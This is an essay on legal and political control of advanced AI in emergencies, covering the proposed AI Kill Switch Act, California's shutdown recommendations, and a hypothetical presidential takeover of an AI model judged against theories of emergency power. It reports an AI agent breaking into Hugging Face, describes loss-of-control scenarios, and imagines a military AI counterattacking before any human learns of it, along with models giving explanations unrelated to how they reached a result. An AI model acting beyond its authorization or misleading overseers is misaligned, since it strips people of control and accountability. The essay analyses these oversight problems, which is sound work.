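The AI Kill Switch Act would require large AI companies to report serious incidents within 15 days and to keep the technical ability to stop their systems. Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that an AI agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models.

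The secretary of homeland security could issue an order only after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence and finding that a "covered incident" had occurred. The order would have to be proportionate and could range from suspending one account to shutting down the whole system. A company that defied it could be fined up to $20 million a day.

The definition of a covered incident combines a strict test with a broad one. The first covers unintended conduct by an AI system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. The second covers a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, this could include an assistant that reorganised someone's files when asked only to search them. A shutdown would be a disproportionate response to such a mistake, but the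 secretary would make the initial judgment of proportionality.

The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider the order, and would have to obey it in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. The bill gives customers no such right, so a hospital that depended on the system would be notified where practicable but could not appeal.

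The bill sets no end date for an order. The secretary would have to report to Congress on the order, but the bill sets no deadline for the report and does not require a vote. A shutdown could therefore last until the secretary lifted it or a court overturned it.

The bill would cover only systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop and earned the company at least $500 million in the previous year. The break-in at Hugging Face might not have qualified because, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out, it began during an internal test of a model that OpenAI had not released. The secretary could revise these definitions each year by regulation. That would help the law keep up with the technology, but it would also let the secretary extend their own power to more companies.

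In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, who will join the House Democratic leadership in January, wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends. In September the Senate blocked a bill by John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, that would have required developers to include a way for people to shut down their systems, according to *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026).

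### California and Bernie Sanders

California may act before Congress does. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill with a similar shutdown requirement in 2024 but revived the idea in an executive order in September 2026 (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). He released the resulting recommendations on 18 November (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

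The recommendations would let the state order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency. They would also require independent safety tests throughout a model's development and let the state limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input. The tests and the limit would apply in normal times, so most of the plan is ordinary regulation.

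Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor of California in January, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Legislators would still have to settle who gives a shutdown order, how long it lasts and who can challenge it. Congress could also restrict what California does. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a separate House bill on oversight of advanced AI, would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as audits and incident reports. One of its sponsors has since outlined a version that would leave in place state laws that are more protective.

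On 2 December Senator Bernie Sanders told the Senate that AI "is a national emergency and demands immediate and bold action from Congress". The speech had no legal effect, because under the National Emergencies Act only the president can declare a national emergency. *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Sanders's bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence has not moved since it went to a Senate committee in September. Sanders plans to bring it back in January, when Democrats will control both chambers.

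Sanders used the word "emergency" to argue for a statute, which Congress would have to debate and pass in the usual way. A president who formally declared an emergency on the same grounds could start using emergency powers that day.

### Using the powers before an emergency

In *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* (2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Kevin Frazier warns that fear of an AI catastrophe may make officials treat emergency powers as normal before any emergency has happened. The June letter gives his warning some support, since Commerce was responding to a tester who had got around a model's safeguards, not to an attack. The warning applies less to the AI Kill Switch Act, which requires an incident to have occurred, although the loose definition of loss of control weakens that protection.

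Supporters of a shutdown power reply that waiting could be dangerous. Lieu argues that AI systems now carry out financial transactions and help run transport, so a failure could quickly do great harm, and that the government needs "clear authority and process" to stop one. Amodei wants the government to be able to block a model that independent testers have found unacceptably dangerous, with protection against political favouritism. He published that proposal days before the Commerce Department's letter arrived. Bill Gates thinks that talk of a kill switch is premature, but that lawmakers should require companies to monitor their systems.

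The June episode is a better argument for legislation than any forecast about the technology. The government has already shown that it will stop a model when it thinks the danger is serious enough, and it will use an unsuitable statute if it has no better one. Rozenshtein therefore wants Congress to set standards and a procedure. The Center for American Progress would accept a temporary power to restrict models if the law also required public disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a way for Congress to overrule the president.

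But officials could bypass such a statute by using existing law, as they could with Ackerman's escalator. For example, Commerce could still send another export-control letter after Congress had passed a more careful law. The Center for American Progress proposes applying the same safeguards whichever legal authority the government uses, but the AI Kill Switch Act, as introduced, has no such rule.

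## The models applied to emergency authority over AI

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used an export law to stop two AI models. Officials could also take command of a model and use it themselves, or let a model make emergency decisions without waiting for a person. The older theories fit an order to stop a model fairly well, because a stopped model does nothing and the remaining questions are who may stop it and for how long. They fit command less well, because a president can use the model to extend every other power of the office. If a model makes the decisions, there may be no official to restrain when it makes them.

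Avbelj (2024), in *Reconceptualizing Constitutionalism in the AI Run Algorithmic Society*, argues that AI has already made conventional constitutional theories obsolete, because people are losing their monopoly on constructing social reality. A court could review an order to stop a model much as the Supreme Court reviewed Truman's seizure of the steel mills, so the claim seems too sweeping for that case, though it is more plausible when a model makes the decision.

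### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, a cyberattack cuts off electricity to much of the eastern United States. The president declares an emergency and takes command of one developer's strongest model for 90 days. The developer's engineers keep it running, but the president's officials direct its work. It searches networks for the intruders, screens bank transfers for payments to them and helps utilities restart their equipment. Power returns within 48 hours. On day 10, the president approves rules that let the model respond to new attacks without human authorization, including by counterattacking foreign networks. If the attackers had been using this model, she might have ordered the developer to shut it down instead.

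The president's legal position would be uncertain. Rozenshtein, who describes a similar crisis, expects a president to invoke the Defense Production Act, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the inherent powers of the office within hours. (He now works at Anthropic, according to LawAI.) None of these plainly authorizes a president to command an AI model, so she could lose in court, as Truman did after seizing the steel mills. Truman's commerce secretary had told the heads of the steel companies to keep running the mills on the government's behalf. A president would probably give an AI developer's executives the same instruction, since few officials know how to operate its systems.

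### Three minutes and one week

Rozenshtein also imagines a military AI system that counterattacks by itself, under authority that it received in advance:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 3:47 a.m. | A foreign military AI probes the control systems of the eastern power grid |
| 30 milliseconds later | US Cyber Command's AI detects the probe and estimates a 99.7 percent chance that it is reconnaissance for a future attack |
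| Less than a second after that | The system chooses a counterattack and finds its authorisation in existing rules |
| About 3:50 a.m. | Its malware has disabled foreign air defences, compromised communications and destabilised the attackers' power grids |
| 3:51 a.m. | A Cyber Command officer learns of the completed operation |
| 7:30 a.m. | The president hears about it at breakfast |
| Later that day | Congressional leaders learn of it from CNN |

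The operation takes about three minutes. Under Ackerman's plan, a president may use emergency powers alone for a week before the legislature votes. A system that ran such operations one after another could finish about 3,360 in that week. South Korea's National Assembly voted down martial law in about two and a half hours, which is very fast for a legislature, but the system could finish about 50 operations in that time. It could finish nearly 27,000 in the eight weeks between Truman's seizure of the mills and the Supreme Court's ruling.

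These figures measure the gap in speed but don't forecast the number of attacks. Breaking into a well-defended military network can take months, so three minutes probably covers only the last step of an attack already prepared, and no country is likely to have 3,360 of those ready. The arithmetic applies better to small domestic decisions. Software can freeze a bank account in far less than three minutes, and a model that screens transfers could freeze many thousands of accounts in the first week.

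Speed is also a weaker objection to legal control than it appears, because Congress can approve rules in advance through ordinary law. It can spend months debating what a machine may do alone, how much certainty is required and which targets it may never attack. Warships have carried guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles since about 1980, and nobody expects a legislature to approve each shot. Taking command of an AI developer is slower and would probably take days, because officials have to serve an order on the company, get its engineers to cooperate and connect the model to government networks. When Truman ordered the seizure of the steel mills, the companies were in court the next day, and a district judge ruled against him within about three weeks.

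This reply works well for stopping or commanding a model. For a model that decides, whether it works depends on who wrote the rules and who has read them. In *Delegating war initiation to machines* (2024), Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argues that using machines that start hostilities may amount to delegating the decision to go to war, and that a state should first check whether its own law allows this. According to UVA Law's *Using Artificial Intelligence in Warfare Creates Constitutional Concerns, Argues Professor*, she wants Congress to pass laws that provide for strong oversight. In the invented example, the president approved the rules alone and without debate, ten days into an emergency and probably in secret.

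Speed could also help the courts. In *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) ask whether designers could make government AI comply with court orders automatically. Such a system might stop within a second of a ruling, far sooner than an army would. But somebody would still have to discover the problem and bring it to a judge, and anyone already harmed would have to seek a remedy against the federal government, which is difficult.

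### Who decides and who holds the model

Schmitt defined the sovereign as whoever decides on the exception. In Rozenshtein's timeline, nobody decides anything between 3:47 and 3:51. A president could withdraw the rules, but not within three minutes.

One answer is that people made the decision earlier. The system estimated a 99.7 percent probability that the probe was reconnaissance for a future attack, not an attack itself. Somebody had therefore already decided that a probe could justify disabling another country's air defences, and how high the probability must be before the system acts, which determines how many mistakes to accept. If the system always acted at exactly 99.7 percent and its estimates were accurate, about ten of the 3,360 operations would be responses to probes that were not preparation for an attack. On this view, the sovereign is whoever can approve the rules, which in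 the example is the president.

Schmitt denied that any rule can describe every emergency in advance, so that answer could not fully satisfy him. Precise rules will not cover a new kind of attack. An instruction to respond in proportion to serious threats would cover it, but only by leaving the model to judge which threats are serious. This is a good reason to write narrow rules and require a person to decide anything they do not cover. The drawback is that an enemy could choose an unusual attack to slow the response.

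Rozenshtein also warns that a president's own AI systems may soon assess threats and determine what counts as an emergency. The evidence for declaring or extending an emergency would then come from a tool the president controls.

The Romans gave emergency powers to someone other than the person who declared the emergency. A Roman version of the example would let the president declare the emergency but give the model to a commissioner whom Congress had approved beforehand. The commissioner's only task would be to restore power and remove the intruders, so the commissioner could not use the model to look for tax evasion. If the office followed the Roman pattern closely, the commissioner could not use it to counterattack either. Ackerman writes that a Roman dictator could defend against a foreign attack but had no authority to launch an offensive war.

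Ackerman thinks the Roman office is unsuitable for modern states, because it would be odd to replace an experienced leader "just when the going got roughest". But a commissioner for one AI model would not replace the president, who would still run the rest of the government. American constitutional law is a bigger obstacle. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Supreme Court held that the president must be able to dismiss an agency's sole director at will. If the president could dismiss the commissioner in the same way, the two offices would not really be separate.

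The emergency has a mixed but mostly poor record against Rossiter's eleven criteria. The 90-day limit satisfies his rule that a government should arrange the end of emergency rule before it begins. The president breaks three other rules, because she starts the emergency herself, does not share control with the opposition, and alone decides whether to renew it. Whether she keeps the powers for too long depends on how the crisis is defined. If it was the blackout, she needed them for only two days. If it was the intrusion, the crisis may not be over, because the intruders may still be inside the networks.

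The other six criteria depend on how she uses the model. Rossiter's rule against excess needs particular attention because a shortage of staff used to help enforce it. A government with a few hundred investigators had to concentrate on the most likely suspects. Rozenshtein points out that the regulator of the American securities industry already uses algorithms to monitor 600 billion transactions a day. A president with a capable model could screen everyone's bank transfers almost as easily as those of a hundred suspects, so the law would have to set the limit that staffing once did.

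### What Congress could inspect

Congress cannot enforce such limits without knowing what the model is doing. Deeks calls this difficulty a "double black box" in Just Security's *The Double Black Box*. The inner box is the AI system, whose users and even programmers generally cannot tell why it reached a particular recommendation. The outer box is state secrecy. Officials classify their security decisions, courts mostly defer to them, and Congress has too few staff and too little expertise to check them properly.

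The two problems are worse together because outside experts who could test the model may lack access to the classified data, while officials with access may not know how to test it. Deeks expects it to become harder to determine whether an action was lawful or sensible, identify who was at fault, and make the government justify it. Miller Center's *Losing public law values*, an excerpt from her book, adds that secrecy can make decisions worse because fewer people take part in them. Patel (2025) reports in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI* that security agencies are already rushing to fit AI into their work, most of which is classified.

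Deeks hopes for some restraint from outsiders whose help the government needs, including foreign allies, American states and technology companies. The takeover in the example would make the companies less able to provide it. The developer could refuse a request or complain to Congress before the takeover, but afterwards its engineers would work under government orders and probably secrecy rules.

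Ackerman's rising majorities would have little effect within 90 days. Congress would first vote on day 7, when a simple majority is enough. If it approved two months, the next vote would come around day 67, and 60 percent would be enough to extend the president's emergency powers past day 90. If it approved three months, that approval would last until about day 97, so no second vote would be needed within the 90 days. The 70 and 80 percent thresholds would not apply in either case.

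A version for AI could use shorter periods. With renewals every two weeks, for example, Congress would vote on days 7, 21, 35 and 49, and by day 49 the president would need 80 percent of the vote. Ackerman's own plan might not cover this emergency unless the blackout had killed large numbers of people.

A cyberattack might also prevent a legislature from meeting. Ackerman notes that Germany's constitution provides a joint committee to stand in for both chambers. *In Event of an (AI) Emergency* discusses a related problem in American state constitutions, whose provisions for keeping a government running after a disaster are ambiguous.

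If Congress can meet, its members need to know what they are voting on. To oversee a model under government command, Ackerman's opposition-led committees would need, besides the usual documents:

- every instruction that officials have given it, and every version of its rules for responding to attacks
- a complete log of its actions that nobody in the executive can edit
- a count of the people and networks it has acted against, and of the known mistakes
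- a copy of the same version that their own experts can test

The last item matters because Ackerman worried that officials would hide their mistakes, whereas officials who rely on an opaque model may not know about them. Questioning those officials under oath would not help much.

O'Keefe and colleagues pose research questions about whether government AI could automatically update chosen committees, answer congressional subpoenas or report wrongdoing to Congress by itself. They also suggest, as a subject for research, that a separate AI system might audit it without revealing secrets. Deeks would at least require the executive to report to Congress on its use of AI, and lists the War Powers Resolution's 48-hour reports among possible models. Forty-eight hours is quick for a government, but it is long enough for 960 consecutive three-minute operations.

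Much of this information could become public quite soon. Ackerman argues that an enemy gains little from news of a particular search after about a week, because investigators have moved on. He found that only Ethiopia's constitution deals with controlling information in an emergency. It requires an inquiry board to publish, within a month, the name of everyone arrested because of the emergency and the reasons for each arrest. A similar rule for the model could cover everyone whose account it froze, though a list of the foreign networks it had entered would probably have to stay secret for longer.

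### Who answers for the model's mistakes

Suppose that on day 20 the model traces an intrusion to a network in a friendly country and disables it. The network turns out to serve a hospital, and nobody ordered this particular attack.

Gross's model depends on an official who knowingly breaks the law and says so in public. Here the president can say that she only approved general rules. The officer on duty learned of the attack after it was over, and the developer was following government orders. The hospital may not know whom to accuse because, as O'Keefe and colleagues point out, an AI system can act online without revealing that it belongs to a government. People inside the government exposed the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, but O'Keefe and colleagues expect fewer leaks from official AI systems because designers will normally build them to keep secrets.

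One remedy is to make someone defend the decision to approve the model's rules. A president who lets a model counterattack at 99.7 percent certainty accepts that a few of its targets will be innocent. The law could require her to sign the rules and answer for whatever the model does under them. Captain Little's liability for seizing the *Flying Fish* is a precedent. Deeks suggests that a law for high-risk security AI could follow the covert action statute, which requires a president to approve secret operations abroad in a written finding.

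This departs from Gross, because the president did not knowingly choose to attack a hospital and cannot honestly confess to doing so. But it still leaves someone the public can punish or forgive.

That would be harder if people came to regard the AI system itself as responsible. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) propose treating some AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and businesses. They are describing what the systems do, and expressly do not claim that the systems are persons. An official in trouble might still use the idea to shift blame. In *A World Without Order and the Machine that Runs It*, the blogger racheladamsward cites Albania's adoption of a virtual AI minister as evidence that governments can easily shift political responsibility to technical systems.

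#### Giving reasons

Dyzenhaus holds that officials owe reasons to the people they act against. If the model freezes a shopkeeper's bank account because it links her to the attackers, she might ask a court why. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues observe that the legal standards for delegating power, giving reasons and reviewing decisions still assume a human official.

Oxford Political Review's *The Algorithmic Apologia* (2026) argues that opaque models make rigorous review "a structural impossibility". Its example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin case about a sentencing tool whose workings the maker kept as a trade secret. But the state's supreme court did review the sentence. The court upheld it partly because the trial judge had other reasons for it, and required warnings about the tool's limits in future cases. The secrecy in *Loomis* was commercial, so a legislature could end it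 by requiring disclosure. Disclosure would not remove the opacity of a neural network that its own makers do not understand.

Even so, a court can review the decision without knowing what happened inside the model, just as it reviews police officers' decisions without seeing inside their brains. The shopkeeper needs evidence that she can dispute, such as a payment from her account for a server the attackers used. If an official can produce and defend such evidence, the decision can meet Dyzenhaus's standard even though a model found the evidence. If the official can offer only the model's probability score and the judge accepts it, the hearing is a grey hole. Asking the model for an explanation may not help, because it can generate a fluent one that does not describe what produced the result.

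If thousands of accounts were frozen, most of their holders would also wait a long time for a hearing. The problem also arises outside emergencies. In *AI, the Rule of Law, and Algorithmic Rule by Law*, Smuha (2026) describes governments that use algorithms to allocate welfare benefits and assess asylum applications, and she argues that such systems erode the rule of law. But an official deciding on a welfare payment can usually wait for a person to check the result, which is harder during an attack.

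#### What the public can see

Posner and Vermeule expect public opinion to restrain a president, but people can react only to what they see. If the president shuts down a popular model, millions of users notice within minutes. If she takes command of the developer, the public knows about the takeover, but most of what she does with the model is secret. If the model acts by itself, the public may learn of an operation only when a target complains or somebody leaks it. Public opinion is therefore likely to be weakest as a check when the model acts by itself.

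A commanded model could also help the president shape public opinion. Rozenshtein imagines a government system that sends different voters different messages about the same scandal, and he argues that the First Amendment does not restrict the government's own speech. A president who wanted to show good faith could publicly forbid this use and ask political opponents to check, but this would persuade few people unless the opponents could read the log.

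### After day 90

A Roman dictator gave up his power by resigning, and everyone could see that his lictors had gone. If an AI model has stayed on the developer's computers, a president can return it almost as clearly, because the developer can cancel the government's access. Access that expires automatically on day 90 would improve on the Roman arrangement in one respect, since it would not depend on the holder's willingness to leave. But if officials have copied the model's weights, returning one copy proves little, because nobody could easily show that there are no others.

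Much of what the model produced would be even harder to give back. By day 90 the government would have lists of suspects, connections to banks and telephone networks, and programs the model had written for officials. In Rozenshtein's version of the crisis, the danger passes in 48 hours but nobody dismantles the surveillance, and the infrastructure built in each emergency is there for the next. This is close to what Agamben would predict. A formal end to the emergency would change little if the screening continued.

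Rozenshtein goes further and argues that AI could make the emergency itself permanent, because it also strengthens foreign attackers. He contrasts this with the past, when emergencies were rare and temporary. His own examples weaken this contrast, because they show that American law already had a problem with lasting emergencies, to which AI would add. They include the standing national emergencies and the authorisation for military force that Congress passed after the attacks of September 2001, which was still in effect when he spoke.

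It could still change the nature of that problem. Even Schmitt's dictator needs a normal state of affairs to restore or bring about. Foreign systems may soon probe American networks constantly. A government that treated each probe as part of one emergency would never reach a normal state, and the president could always find a reason for another 90 days.

Some of the tools would be worth keeping, such as repairs to the security flaws the model had found. A law could separate these from the rest by requiring officials to record every dataset, connection and copy as they create it, and to delete each one by day 90 unless Congress voted to keep it by ordinary statute. Ackerman proposes an inquest after every emergency, with an opposition chair and majority, which would publish a report within a year. The inquest could check the deletions only if the record was complete, and the officials with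 the most to hide would be keeping that record.

### The models against the six questions

The following applications of the models to the president's 90-day command include both rules that would apply under a model and predictions of what would happen.

| Model | Who declares? | Who holds the AI model? | What may the holder do? | How does it end? | Who judges afterwards? | Who carries out the orders? |
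|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rome | The president | A separate commissioner | One task | When the task is done, or on day 90 | No special body | People who also have a stake in the republic; software has none |
| Schmitt | Whoever can decide freely, probably the president | The same person | Whatever the danger requires | When that person decides | Nobody with legal authority over the decision | Anyone who obeys |
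| Rossiter | Congress, or the president provisionally | The president, sharing control with the opposition | No more than the crisis requires, and nothing permanent | On a date fixed beforehand, or when Congress decides | Courts, Congress and voters | No specific rule |
| Ackerman | The president for a week, then Congress | The president | Limited powers under opposition scrutiny | When a renewal vote fails | Courts and an opposition-led inquest | Officials who may side with the courts once the powers lapse |
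| Gross | An official who admits to breaking the law | The same official | What she is willing to defend in public | No fixed rule | The public, juries and Congress | People who risk punishment; software does not |
| Dyzenhaus | An official whose reasons a court can review | An official whom the law still binds | What she can justify to the people affected | When she can no longer justify it | Courts and expert tribunals, during the emergency too | Officials who can explain each decision |
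| Posner and Vermeule | The president | The president | What the public will tolerate | When public support runs out | Mainly voters | No specific rule |
| Agamben | Perhaps nobody, since no declaration is necessary | The executive | Whatever the tools allow | It does not really end | Nobody, because the time for judgement never comes | Officials and systems whose orders have the force of law |
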